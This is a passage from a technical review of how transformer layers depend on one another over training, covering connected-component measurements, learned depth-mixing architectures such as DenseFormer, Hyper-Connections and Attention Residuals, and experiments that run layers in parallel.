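$$\delta_{ij}(x) = g_j\big(x + g_i(x)\big) - g_j(x)$$

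The connected component of layer $i$ and a later layer $j$ is the change in layer $j$'s write caused by layer $i$'s write. In the linear network from the first section, the connected component of layers 1 and 2 is $W_2 W_1 x_0$, the last term of the expanded sum.

The same quantity can be calculated from complete outputs. Let $F^S(x)$ be the stream after running only the layers in the set $S$, in their usual order. The connected component is then the result with both layers, minus the result with each one alone, plus the original input:

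$$U_{\{i,j\}} = F^{\{i,j\}} - F^{\{i\}} - F^{\{j\}} + F^{\emptyset}$$

This form extends to more layers. For three layers, one starts with the result of all three, subtracts the results of the three pairs, adds back the results of the three single layers, and subtracts the input. In general,

$$U_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, F^S$$

where $|T|$ is the number of layers in the set. What remains is the part that requires all the layers in $T$ and that no smaller set can account for.

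A stream with a single number shows the calculation. The input is 8, and each of three layers adds half of what it receives.

| Layers run | Result |
|---|---|
| none | 8 |
| any one | 12 |
| any two | 18 |
| all three | 27 |

For the first two layers, the connected component is $18 - 12 - 12 + 8 = 2$. Layer 2 writes 6 in the normal run and would write 4 without layer 1, which is also a difference of 2. For all three layers, the connected component is $27 - 54 + 36 - 8 = 1$.

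To compare checkpoints, Kim and Lim divide the length of the connected component by the length of the vector that the last layer in the set writes when all the others are present. In the example, this gives 2/6, or 0.33, for two layers and 1/9, or 0.11, for three.

For two adjacent layers, this is the same relative change as in Csordás and colleagues' skip-a-layer experiment, including the constant part. But Kim and Lim average over tokens and then over all windows of adjacent layers instead of keeping the largest value, so their figures describe typical behaviour.

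### Growth over training

Kim and Lim applied the measure to five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, using text from Wikipedia. All of these models have public checkpoints. The table gives the normalised values at the first and last checkpoints they analysed.

| Model | Layers | Two layers, first | Two layers, last | Three layers, first | Three layers, last | Six layers, first | Six layers, last |
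|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 1.38 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 1.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
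| Amber-7B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The value rose in every model and for every window size from two to six layers. For adjacent pairs, it rose from 0.30–0.43 to 0.52–0.80, a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For six-layer windows, it rose from a few hundredths to between 0.37 and 1.40. In Pythia-1.4B, the values stayed near their starting level for roughly the first 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, and then climbed.

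Dependence between adjacent layers, unlike coupling, exists at the start of training, because even a layer with random weights produces a different output when its input changes. The Pythia baselines are from before training, but the OLMo and Amber baselines are from the earliest released checkpoints, which may already reflect some learning.

The values for pairs also vary with the number of layers. At both the start and the end of training, they are highest in the two 16-layer models and lowest in the 32-layer ones, as the equal-share baseline predicts. Kim and Lim remove this effect of depth by comparing each model with its own starting point.

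Kim and Lim's results do not rule out another explanation: training may make each layer's output larger relative to the residual stream it is added to. Removing a layer would then change the next layer's input more, even if the two layers were no better aligned. Kim and Lim note that they do not adjust for the size of the earlier layers' outputs.

In Pythia-410M, the strongest windows ended up in the early interior layers. This is broadly consistent with Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers in the first half influence later computation more than those in the second half.

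### Why the value is not a fraction

A layer's write is the sum of the connected component and what the layer would have written anyway, but the lengths of these two parts need not add up to the length of the write. If the parts are perpendicular and the connected component has a relative length of 0.6, the other part has a relative length of 0.8. A value of 0.6 therefore does not mean that 60% of the write depends on the previous layer.

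The value can also exceed 1 when the previous layer suppresses most of what the next one would have written. For example, if a layer would write 4 on its own but writes only 1 after the previous layer has acted, the connected component is −3, three times the size of the actual write.

Values for larger windows need even more caution. For six layers, the connected component combines 32 versions of what the sixth layer would write, each with a different selection of the other five layers present. Half are added and half are subtracted, and in untrained models they nearly cancel, which explains the very low starting values. If all 32 were instead equally long and mutually perpendicular, their combination would be 5.7 times as long as any one version.

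A value of 1.40 could therefore mean that the sixth layer uses a computation that needs all five layers before it, or that trained layers respond erratically to streams with several writes missing, which never occur in normal use. Kim and Lim acknowledge that their method creates such artificial states. The values for pairs are easier to interpret because they require removing only one layer.

### Deleting the connected component

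To test whether the connected component matters for predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream just after the last layer in the window and ran the rest of the model normally. For a window of two layers, this gives the same result as running both layers in parallel on the same input, an experiment described in a later section. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place.

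The table shows the factor by which each deletion raised perplexity for adjacent pairs.

| Model | Connected component deleted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| OLMo-1B | 218 | 18.6 |
| Amber-7B | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Deleting the connected component did more damage in all 35 combinations of model and window size, but the margin varied widely. The factors were 809 and 2.0 for windows of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, and 1.1 and 1.04 for windows of four in Amber-7B. They also rose and fell irregularly with window size, so the consistent direction is more informative than any single factor.

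The result shows that what a layer writes in response to its neighbour affects the model's predictions. But the random vector is a lenient control, because in a stream with thousands of dimensions it points mostly in directions that later layers hardly read, whereas the connected component is made of a layer's own writes. Subtracting the connected component of a different token would be a stricter control, because that vector would also lie in directions the layer normally uses.

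Kim and Lim also removed blocks of consecutive layers. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the four-layer block with the weakest connected computation raised perplexity from 19.3 to 39.7, while removing the block with the strongest, near the start of the model, raised it to 8,146. The harm from removing several neighbouring layers together therefore depends greatly on which layers they are. However, every later layer loses the block's output, so the experiment does not show how much the next layer in particular depends on it.

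### Similarity and dependence

Kim and Lim compared the connected component of each pair of layers with the similarity of their representations. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same tokens and ignores rotation and overall scale. The correlation was negative in all seven models, from −0.19 in Pythia-6.9B to −0.66 in Pythia-1B, so layers with more similar representations tended to depend on each other less.

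The growth of the connected component during training seems to conflict with Aubry and colleagues' finding that neighbouring layers come to act more alike. They interpret this coupling as redundancy between layers, and use it to explain why removing or reordering layers often does little harm. If they are right, one might expect neighbours to need each other less as training proceeds.

The two results are compatible because CKA and coupling measure different things. CKA compares the contents of the stream at two depths. When a layer writes little to the stream, the contents hardly change, so similarity is high. Removing that layer's output would also barely change the next layer's input, so the connected component is small. This alone could produce a negative correlation, regardless of the directions in which the two layers act.

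Coupling instead concerns how layers respond to changes in their input. When layer $i$ writes a small vector, the connected component is approximately

$$\delta_{ij}(x) \approx J_j\, g_i(x)$$

so it is large if what layer $i$ writes lies along the leading input directions of layer $j$. Coupling does not test this, because it compares layer $j$'s input directions with those of layer $i$, not with what layer $i$ writes. A pair can therefore be strongly coupled and have either a large or a small connected component.

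The two studies also make different comparisons, since the correlation is across pairs of layers in a trained model and the growth is across checkpoints. Coupling and dependence could both rise on average during training even if the most strongly coupled pairs were among the least dependent. Both studies include Pythia 6.9B, but neither measured both quantities for the same pairs of layers in that model, which would show whether the two rise together.

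The redundancy interpretation is also too simple for Amber-7B, where removing the pair of adjacent layers with the highest CKA raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the pair with the lowest CKA raised it only to 26.9. Layers with a small connected component are not necessarily dispensable either, because a layer can make an important contribution that does not depend on its neighbour. In Pythia-1B, for example, removing the adjacent pair with the smallest connected component did more damage than removing the pair with the largest.

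### Whether neighbours matter more than distant layers

Kim and Lim's main measurements cover only windows of adjacent layers. They show that neighbours come to matter more during training, but not that neighbours matter more than distant layers. Dependence on distant layers might have grown just as much.

The paper describes all its measurements as limited to adjacent windows, and it lists coordination between distant layers as "largely unmeasured". The comparison with CKA may be an exception, because the caption to those results describes the correlation as "over all layer pairs". If that includes distant pairs, the negative correlation is mild evidence against locality, because nearby layers usually have the most similar representations. The paper does not break the values down by distance, so this is a guess.

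Even with such a breakdown, the values for distant pairs would be hard to compare with those for neighbours, because the formula runs only the selected layers. For layers 5 and 20, it would pass the output of layer 5 straight to layer 20 and skip the 14 layers between, so layer 20 would receive an input unlike any it gets in normal use. A better test would be to remove one write from the layer's actual input, as in the direct-effect experiments, and repeat this at successive checkpoints to see whether the bias towards recent layers grows.

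Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, compared several distances between layers over the course of training, but in networks much simpler than transformers. These networks had five layers and no residual stream, and learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. At different stages of training, Lee copied a network, altered the weights of one layer over 32 updates, and trained the copy alongside the original. Lee then measured how much the weights of the other layers diverged between the two networks.

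During training, most networks developed the same order among layers 2 to 5: adjacent layers responded most to each other, layers two apart less, and layers three apart least. Of 512 networks trained with AdamW, a standard training method, 30.3% showed this order early in training and 99.6% showed it late. With a noisier training method, the share rose from 26.1% to 92.1%. The order also appeared in 14 AdamW networks that had memorised their training examples but never learned to answer new ones.

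Only one pair, layers 2 and 5, was three layers apart, so a weak layer at either end could distort the comparison. After correcting for the overall strength of each layer, Lee still found that neighbouring layers responded more than layers two apart in 99.4% of the AdamW networks and 72.7% of the others. Testing whether the response keeps falling at greater distances would require deeper networks.

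This is evidence that locality can develop through training, but it concerns how layers affect each other's learning, not how they use each other's outputs. Lee attributes the effect to neighbours whose strongest output and input directions line up, as they did almost perfectly in the AdamW networks. This explanation may not apply to transformers. Transformer layers, unlike the layers of these networks, can read more than the previous layer's output, and in Llama 3.1 8B the corresponding match between neighbours was barely above chance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (a 2026 thesis) likewise found that a weak alignment between consecutive layers of larger networks, including a transformer, appeared early in training and then faded.

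## Models that learn how strongly to read each earlier layer

Several newer designs replace the fixed coefficient of one on every earlier output with learnable coefficients, so they can be used to test locality. The three main ones, DenseFormer, Hyper-Connections and Attention Residuals, all start training with equal weight on every earlier output, so any preference for recent layers develops during training. Researchers can also retrain such a model without the distant outputs and measure how much worse its predictions become.

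### DenseFormer

Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *DenseFormer*, placed a weighted average after each layer. If $x_j$ is the output of layer $j$ and $x_0$ is the embedding, the layer after layer $i$ receives

$$y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} \alpha_{i,j}\, x_j$$

Each $\alpha_{i,j}$ is a single learned number, the same for all tokens. At the start of training $\alpha_{i,i}$ is 1 and the others are 0, which makes the model a standard transformer. The averages add only 1,224 parameters to a 48-layer model, yet they lowered its perplexity on web text from 18.61 to 17.84. A standard transformer needed 72 layers to do as well.

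The learned weights formed nearly the same pattern in 48-layer and 72-layer models and with different random seeds. The weights were high for the current layer's output, the outputs just before it, and the embedding. Near the end of the model, a group of layers gave high weight to all the earlier outputs within the group.

The band of high weights next to the diagonal looks like locality, but $x_j$ is the whole stream after layer $j$, including everything that earlier layers wrote. Suppose that the model has behaved like a standard transformer up to layer 2, so that $x_1 = e + d_1$ and $x_2 = e + d_1 + d_2$. If the next layer's input is $x_2$ plus half of $x_1$, it equals

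$$y_2 = 1.5\,e + 1.5\,d_1 + d_2$$

A positive weight on the previous output strengthens the older writes relative to the newest one, and a negative weight does the reverse. DenseFormer's map therefore shows that the model uses nearby outputs, but not that it gives more weight to recent writes.

### Hyper-Connections

*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones, usually four. Before each sublayer, one set of learned weights combines the streams into a single input. After the sublayer, another set determines how much of the output goes into each stream, and a small matrix mixes the streams. In the main version, these weights also depend on the current token.

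None of the weights refers to a particular earlier sublayer, but multiplying them together gives a coefficient for every pair. The output of sublayer $j$ enters the input of a later sublayer $k$ with the coefficient

$$c_{kj} = b_j \Big(\prod_{t=j+1}^{k-1} R_t\Big)\, a_k$$

Here $b_j$ contains the weights sublayer $j$ uses to write to the streams, $a_k$ contains the weights sublayer $k$ uses to read from them, and $R_t$ is the mixing matrix at sublayer $t$. The coefficients form a grid indexed by source and target, and all equal 1 at the start of training.

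With only one stream, $b_j$, $R_t$ and $a_k$ are plain numbers. The model can make old outputs fade by shrinking the stream at each step, but it cannot preserve the oldest outputs while the rest fade. A second stream removes this restriction. In the invented example below, the model halves the contents of one stream at every step and does not shrink the other. Sublayer 1 writes to both streams, sublayers 2 to 6 write only to the fading one, and sublayer 7 reads the sum of the two.

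| Source | Coefficient through the fading stream | Coefficient through the lasting stream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayer 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sublayer 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sublayer 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sublayer 3 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Sublayer 2 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Sublayer 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 1.03 |

The map that Zhu and colleagues obtained from a 16-layer model with about a billion parameters has the same general shape. Sublayers read mainly from a few outputs just before them, and most also read from the embedding and the first feed-forward sublayer. A version whose weights did not adjust to the token learned the same pattern. The one-stream version could not form it and predicted text slightly worse than a standard transformer, with a validation loss of 2.819 against 2.811. With four streams the loss was 2.781. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.)

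These coefficients apply to separate outputs, so they are better evidence of locality than DenseFormer's weights. Training started from equal coefficients and ended with larger ones at short distances. There were exceptions, even between adjacent sublayers. In the sixth layer, the attention output contributed very little to the input of the feed-forward sublayer directly after it, so the two could have run in parallel.

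### Attention Residuals

Hyper-Connections combine all earlier outputs into a fixed number of streams. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) instead keeps every earlier output separately available. González-Martínez and colleagues call the two approaches implicit and explicit depth mixing.

The method borrows the weighting step of an attention head but applies it to depth instead of position. Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of sublayer $i$. The input to sublayer $l$ is

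$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{\exp\big(\langle q_l, \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\rangle\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp\big(\langle q_l, \text{RMSNorm}(v_j)\rangle\big)}$$

The vector $q_l$, called the query, is a learned parameter of sublayer $l$. Its dot product with each normalised earlier output is that output's score. The second formula, a softmax, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 0, 0 and 2 become weights of about 11%, 11% and 79%. The query is the same for every token, but the weights vary because the earlier outputs differ between tokens.

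Every query starts at zero, so all scores are zero and the model begins training at the equal-share baseline, with the same weight on every source. The last sublayer of a 16-layer model can draw on the embedding and 31 earlier outputs, so an equal share is about 3%. The Kimi Team reports that starting at zero was necessary to keep training stable.

The learned map comes from a 16-layer model that uses 436 million parameters per token. On average across tokens, each sublayer gives the most weight to the output immediately before it. The embedding keeps some weight throughout the model, and a few sublayers have strong long-range links, such as one from early sources to the fourth layer. The Kimi Team calls this pattern "preserved locality".

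An earlier layer's contribution depends on the length of its output as well as its weight. The normalisation in the formula applies only to the scores, so long outputs keep their full length in the sum. An output of length 1 with a weight of 0.6 contributes as much as an output of length 6 with a weight of 0.1. Averaging over tokens also hides links that are strong on only a few tokens.

### Attention and feed-forward sublayers

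Feed-forward sublayers in the Kimi Team's model read mainly from recent outputs, while attention sublayers read from a wider range of depths. Part of this difference follows from the order of the sublayers. The output just before a feed-forward sublayer comes from the attention sublayer in the same layer, so a high weight on it doesn't show a dependence between layers. A high weight on the preceding output shows a dependence between adjacent layers only for attention sublayers, because they come right after the previous layer.

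Zhu and colleagues reported that the outputs of attention sublayers in their Hyper-Connections model tend to have fewer long-range connections. Attention outputs in roughly the first half of the layers contributed hardly anything at long range, while feed-forward outputs remained available for much longer. This doesn't contradict the Kimi Team's finding, which is about the inputs that attention sublayers receive.

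The two findings fit together if attention sublayers gather information from many depths and produce results mostly for the next feed-forward sublayer. This is only a possible reading, since the results come from different models. Three quarters of the attention sublayers in the Kimi Team's model also use a form of attention that needs less computation than the standard one, which may affect what they need to read.

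### The embedding

All three designs give substantial weight to the embedding, the most distant source for every late layer. Knittel and Pfister's map could not show this pattern.

The embedding is also less useful at the end of the model in these designs. DenseFormer's weights on it are positive in the earlier layers and negative in the later ones. Pagliardini and colleagues found that the input to each layer stayed similar to the token's embedding for much of DenseFormer before the similarity fell, whereas in a standard transformer it fell early. Their explanation is that the model first processes the current token and later has to remove it to predict the next one.

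In the Hyper-Connections model, the embedding contributes to nearly every sublayer but not to the final prediction. Many of its long-range connections are stored twice, with a positive coefficient in one stream and a negative one in another. A sublayer can read such a connection by weighting the two streams differently. At the end, the model adds all the streams, and the two copies cancel.

An experiment by the Kimi Team suggests how much access to the embedding helps. It used the block version of Attention Residuals, which adds up the outputs within each block of sublayers and assigns weights only to the embedding, the finished blocks and the running sum of the current block. With all 32 sublayers in a single block, the model can adjust only how strongly each sublayer reads the embedding relative to the sum of the other earlier outputs. This alone lowered the validation loss from 1.766 to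 1.757, nearly a third of the improvement from full Attention Residuals.

### Training without distant outputs

The Kimi Team also trained a version in which each sublayer could read only the embedding and the eight most recent sublayer outputs, or four layers' worth. The table compares it with other versions of the same 16-layer model. The last column gives each version's improvement over the standard transformer as a share of the improvement from full access.

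| What each sublayer reads | Validation loss | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 1.766 | 0% |
| Embedding and the eight most recent outputs, weighted | 1.764 | 7% |
| Embedding, and the sum of all other outputs | 1.757 | 31% |
| All earlier outputs, with weights that do not vary by token | 1.749 | 59% |
| Embedding and sums over blocks of four sublayers | 1.746 | 69% |
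| All earlier outputs, weighted separately | 1.737 | 100% |

Judging by the colours of the learned map, the eight most recent outputs receive most of the weight, but the model that could read only these outputs and the embedding gained almost nothing. The Kimi Team concludes that selective access to distant layers matters more than access to many nearby ones.

The 7% is the net effect of two differences between the windowed model and the standard transformer, so it does not measure how useful the recent outputs are. The windowed model can choose how to weight recent outputs, which should help, but it loses the standard transformer's direct access to older ones. The first nine sublayers lose nothing, since they have at most eight earlier outputs, but the last sublayer loses access to 23 of its 31.

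The result is also quite favourable to locality, because a model that discards most older outputs predicted text as well as a standard transformer that keeps all of them. This design has no running sum, so information older than eight sublayers, apart from the embedding, survives only if a more recent sublayer has written it again. The trained sublayers evidently pass on what is needed. Direct access to distant layers is therefore unnecessary for ordinary performance at this depth, although it allows better performance.

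The weights measure how a model that can read every source divides its input on average, while the losses measure how well a model can do if it has to learn without some of those sources. A source can have a low average weight and still improve predictions. For example, a sublayer may need its predecessor's output on every token and a particular distant output on only a few.

Pagliardini and colleagues set DenseFormer's smallest weights to zero after training. Most of the weights between layers were small, but perplexity rose sharply once more than about 15% of the weights had been removed. This test is harsher than training without those connections, because the model has no chance to adapt.

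They also trained 48-layer DenseFormers with restricted access to earlier layers from the start. The version limited to the four most recent layer outputs and the embedding reached a perplexity of 18.28, which is about 43% of the gain from full access. The Kimi Team's window test kept only 7%, probably because each of DenseFormer's outputs contains the entire stream up to that point. A model with a restricted window can't weight older layers separately, but it still receives what they wrote to the stream.

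A version with more widely spaced outputs worked much better. Each average combined the current output with those 12, 24 and 36 layers earlier, where these existed. This version reached a perplexity of 17.96, or 84% of the full gain, with about half as many weights as the four-layer window. When a layer already receives the current stream, a few widely spaced older versions of it are more useful than several recent ones. Neighbouring versions differ only by what one layer adds, so recent ones add little to the current stream.

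DenseFormer brought no improvement when the Kimi Team tested it in the 16-layer model, with a loss of 1.767. The Kimi Team attributes this to DenseFormer using the same weights for every token. But the team's version of Attention Residuals with such weights reached 1.749, so fixed weights cannot be the whole explanation. DenseFormer also mixes whole streams, while Attention Residuals mixes separate sublayer outputs.

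### Learned weights in deeper models

*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten designs under the same training conditions, keeping the number of parameters near 400 million by making deeper models narrower. The loss of standard pre-norm models rose from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32. Over the same range, the loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718 for Full Attention Residuals and from 2.729 to 2.699 for Hyper-Connections. Both of these designs continued to improve up to 70 layers.

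They also mapped the learned weights. For Hyper-Connections, they multiplied out the coefficients as Zhu and colleagues had done. The coefficients were again largest at short distances but remained substantial over longer ones, so two separately trained models now show the decline with distance. For full Attention Residuals, Wang and colleagues emphasise direct access to earlier outputs and do not describe how the weights change with distance.

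To test whether late layers affect each other, they measured the causal score, the relative change from Csordás and colleagues' skip-a-layer experiment. They counted only skipped layers in the last three quarters of the model, because the first few layers have strong effects in almost every design. This leaves roughly 300 layer pairs in 32-layer models.

| Design | Pairs with a causal score above 0.45 | Pairs of layers whose exchange changed the loss by more than 15% |
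|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-Connections | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full Attention Residuals | about 16% | about 46% |

Deep transformers therefore don't have to show the weak influence between late layers that Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. In a pre-norm model, each late layer's output is a small part of a large sum, while learned weights can make a single layer's output a large part of the next layer's input. But even in full Attention Residuals, five out of six layer pairs stay below the threshold.

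The percentages don't show whether the extra strong effects are between neighbouring layers, distant layers, or both, because they treat all pairs of layers alike, however far apart they are. The designs are also hard to compare directly. The causal score uses the change in a model's hidden state from one layer to the next, which in a pre-norm model is what the layer adds to the running sum. Attention Residuals has no running sum, and in another measurement Wang and colleagues take its hidden state to be the weighted mixture of earlier outputs. If they did the same here, skipping a source would change this mixture even where no later sublayer responds to the source.

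A similar reservation applies to swapping layers. If training has fitted the mixing weights to the output of a particular layer, they may work poorly when another layer takes its place, regardless of what the two layers compute. The greater sensitivity to layer order may therefore come partly from the mixing weights rather than the layers.

Removing one layer at a time and testing the models on science questions gave more mixed results. Pre-norm and Hyper-Connections models both relied heavily on the first layer, while removing one of the others usually did modest damage. Full Attention Residuals was sensitive to the removal of a wider range of layers and depended strongly on both the first and last layers. Its intermediate predictions also approached the final answer less steadily. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves some earlier outputs and combines them only near the end.

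### The versions in released models

Wang and colleagues name DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 as major models that have adopted these designs. DeepSeek V4 uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which are intended to make large-scale training more stable. Kimi K3 uses the block version of Attention Residuals, which needs less memory than the full version. In DepthBench, neither variant benefited from additional layers as consistently as the original designs did. In both cases, the reason seems to involve which earlier outputs a layer can still tell apart.

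In mHC, the entries of each mixing matrix are non-negative, and every row and column sums to approximately one, so mixing the streams resembles repeated averaging. Suppose there are two streams, and at every sublayer each keeps 90% of its own contents and takes 10% of the other's. The difference between them shrinks to 80% of its previous size at each sublayer, and after ten sublayers 11% of it is left.

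When the mixing is complete, the coefficient between a distant source $j$ and a target $k$ becomes

$$c_{kj} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_s b_{j,s}\Big)\Big(\sum_s a_{k,s}\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of streams and $s$ runs over them. The coefficient is now the product of one number for the source and one for the target. If one distant source has twice the coefficient of another for some target, it has twice the coefficient for every other target too. A layer can still distinguish recent outputs, which have not had time to spread evenly across the streams, but it can no longer single out a distant one.

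The trained models were close to this limit. Wang and colleagues multiplied together all the mixing matrices and calculated the effective number of independent streams that remained, out of a possible four. It was 1.44 to 1.65 in mHC and 2.53 to 2.81 in the original Hyper-Connections. In the 32-layer mHC model, the streams had become almost parallel. The constraint may therefore make long-range access less selective, regardless of what the layers would otherwise have learned to read.

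The first layers in the block version of Attention Residuals showed the opposite of locality. They gave essentially no weight to the running sum of recent outputs and each read the embedding instead. This was true of the first 2 layers in a 16-layer model, the first 5 in a 24-layer model and the first 8 in a 32-layer model. Since these layers all received practically the same input, they could not build on each other's results. A quarter of the 32-layer model therefore added no sequential depth. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why the block version stopped improving as they added layers.

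The Kimi Team had reported that the block version preserves the main features of the full version, including the emphasis on the most recent source. They were describing the whole map of a different model, so their description can be true in general even if some early layers depart from it. The models in DepthBench also show that a trained model can lack locality across a considerable stretch of its layers and still have a lower overall loss than a standard transformer.

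### Variants of Attention Residuals

Some later papers give more information about the weights over depth, but none reports averages by distance. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) trained a 28-layer model with learned weights over earlier layers and found that the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers. They describe this as a collapse towards uniform weights, but with about 28 sources an equal share would be under 0.04, so the largest weight was still more than five times an equal share.

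The result also does not apply to the Kimi Team's full version. Luo and colleagues wrote their own implementation, in which the sources are running sums of everything up to a given layer. Neighbouring running sums are so similar that any query gives them nearly the same score. When they instead used the change made by each group of layers as a source, the largest weight stayed at around 0.6. The choice of source affects how concentrated the weights appear, just as the choice of dictionary affects the length of links in an attribution graph.

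The difference also affected performance. In a model with about a billion parameters, the version with running sums had a perplexity of 31.76, worse than the standard transformer's 29.70, while the version that weighted the changes had 29.19. In *Dual Attention Residuals*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the Kimi Team's formulation, with separate sublayer outputs or block sums as sources, and obtained lower losses than a standard transformer at every size they tested. At the largest size, 7 billion parameters, the loss was 2.785, compared with 2.814 for the standard transformer.

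Yu and colleagues also developed a design with two streams, each of which uses the other to decide which earlier blocks to read. This lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's loss further, to 2.739. The two streams learned different weights over the same earlier blocks, for the inputs of both attention and feed-forward sublayers, so a single preferred distance for each sublayer would not describe such a model.

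Different parts of a single layer's input can weight the earlier layers differently. The original method applies the same weight to every entry of an earlier output. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) divides the vector into parts, usually eight, and gives each part its own weights for the earlier outputs. In a model with about a billion parameters, the weight that one part gave to an earlier output differed from the average over all parts by as much as 0.28. With random queries of the same size, the largest difference was 0.067. The pattern was similar on a separate sample of text, so it was not just noise.

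The Kimi Team had tried splitting the vector into 16 parts in the block version. The loss rose from 1.746 to 1.752, and the team concluded that the best mixture is largely the same for the whole vector. In Luo and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model, 16 sets of weights also gave a higher loss than a single set (2.895 against 2.876), but eight sets gave a lower one (2.848). The Kimi Team's test therefore does not rule out a benefit from splitting the vector into fewer than 16 parts.

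A map with one weight per source can't show when different parts of the vector draw on different depths. A sublayer could take some of its information almost entirely from the previous layer and some from much further back, but its single set of weights would look moderately local.

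## Withholding the previous layer's output

The Kimi Team's windowed model could read only recent outputs. Other researchers have done the reverse and kept a layer from reading the output of the layer just before it. Most of them wanted faster models, since two layers can run at the same time on separate processors if neither needs the other's output. Their experiments also test the strongest claim about adjacent layers, that a layer cannot work without the previous layer's output.

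### Running layers side by side

With $g_i(x)$ again standing for what layer $i$ writes when it reads $x$, a normal run of layer $i$ and the next layer, $j$, gives the stream

$$x + g_i(x) + g_j\big(x + g_i(x)\big)$$

If the two layers run in parallel, both read $x$, and the result is

$$x + g_i(x) + g_j(x)$$

The output of running the two layers in sequence minus the output of running them in parallel is $g_j(x + g_i(x)) - g_j(x)$, which is the pair's connected component. Running two layers in parallel is therefore the same intervention as deleting the connected component, as Kim and Lim did. In the single-number example where each layer adds half of what it receives, two layers turn 8 into 18 in sequence and 16 in parallel, so the connected component is 2.

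This intervention removes layer $i$'s output only from the input to layer $j$. The output is still added to the residual stream, so every layer after $j$ can read it. Skipping layer $i$ is a much broader intervention because it removes the output from the input to all later layers.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CQIL*, tested one layer at a time in the 32-layer LLaMA-7B. They gave each layer the input of a layer one or more positions earlier and measured perplexity, which was originally about 6. Taking the input from one position earlier is the same as running two neighbouring layers in parallel. Most middle layers tolerated the change well, while layers near both ends were sensitive to it. Zou and colleagues suggest that errors in early layers grow as they pass through the rest of the model, and that errors in the last layers directly affect the output.

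Larger steps back withhold the outputs of several recent layers at once. None of the substitutions withholds only a distant layer's output, so they don't show whether losing the previous layer's output does more harm than losing any other layer's.

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, changed many layers at once in Llama 2 7B, which also has 32 layers. When layers 17 to 27 all read the same input, perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.3. The paper gives the resulting depth as 23 sequential steps. They also ran layers 4 to 29 as consecutive pairs, with both layers in a pair reading the output of the pair before. This raised perplexity to 9.1, with only 19 sequential steps. Groups of three did worse than pairs, but the paper gives no figure for them.

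The number of lost connections helps to explain these results. Running ten layers in parallel removes 45 connections, one from each layer to every later one, and nine of these are between neighbours. The 13 pairs lose only 13 connections, all between neighbours. The damage is similar, which could be because connections between neighbours matter more or because the pairs also extend into earlier layers, which are more sensitive. Each group of three loses three connections, so twelve layers lose twelve connections when grouped in threes and six when grouped in pairs.

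### Benchmark losses and fine-tuning

Calvo González and colleagues also tested pairs on multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). Guessing would give about 25% on each.

| Model | Pairs in parallel | MMLU | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
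| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 45.8 | 52.0 | 78.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 46.3 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 45.3 | 49.5 | 76.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9 | 35.2 | 44.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 56.1 | 48.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 54.8 | 47.4 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 46.9 | 45.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 31.1 | 36.5 | 64.1 |

As more pairs were added, accuracy hardly changed at first and then fell steeply, especially on MMLU. In each model the paired stretch always ended at the same layer, so each added pair came earlier in the model than the existing pairs. The steep fall may come from the number of pairs or from reaching layers whose outputs the next layer depends on more.

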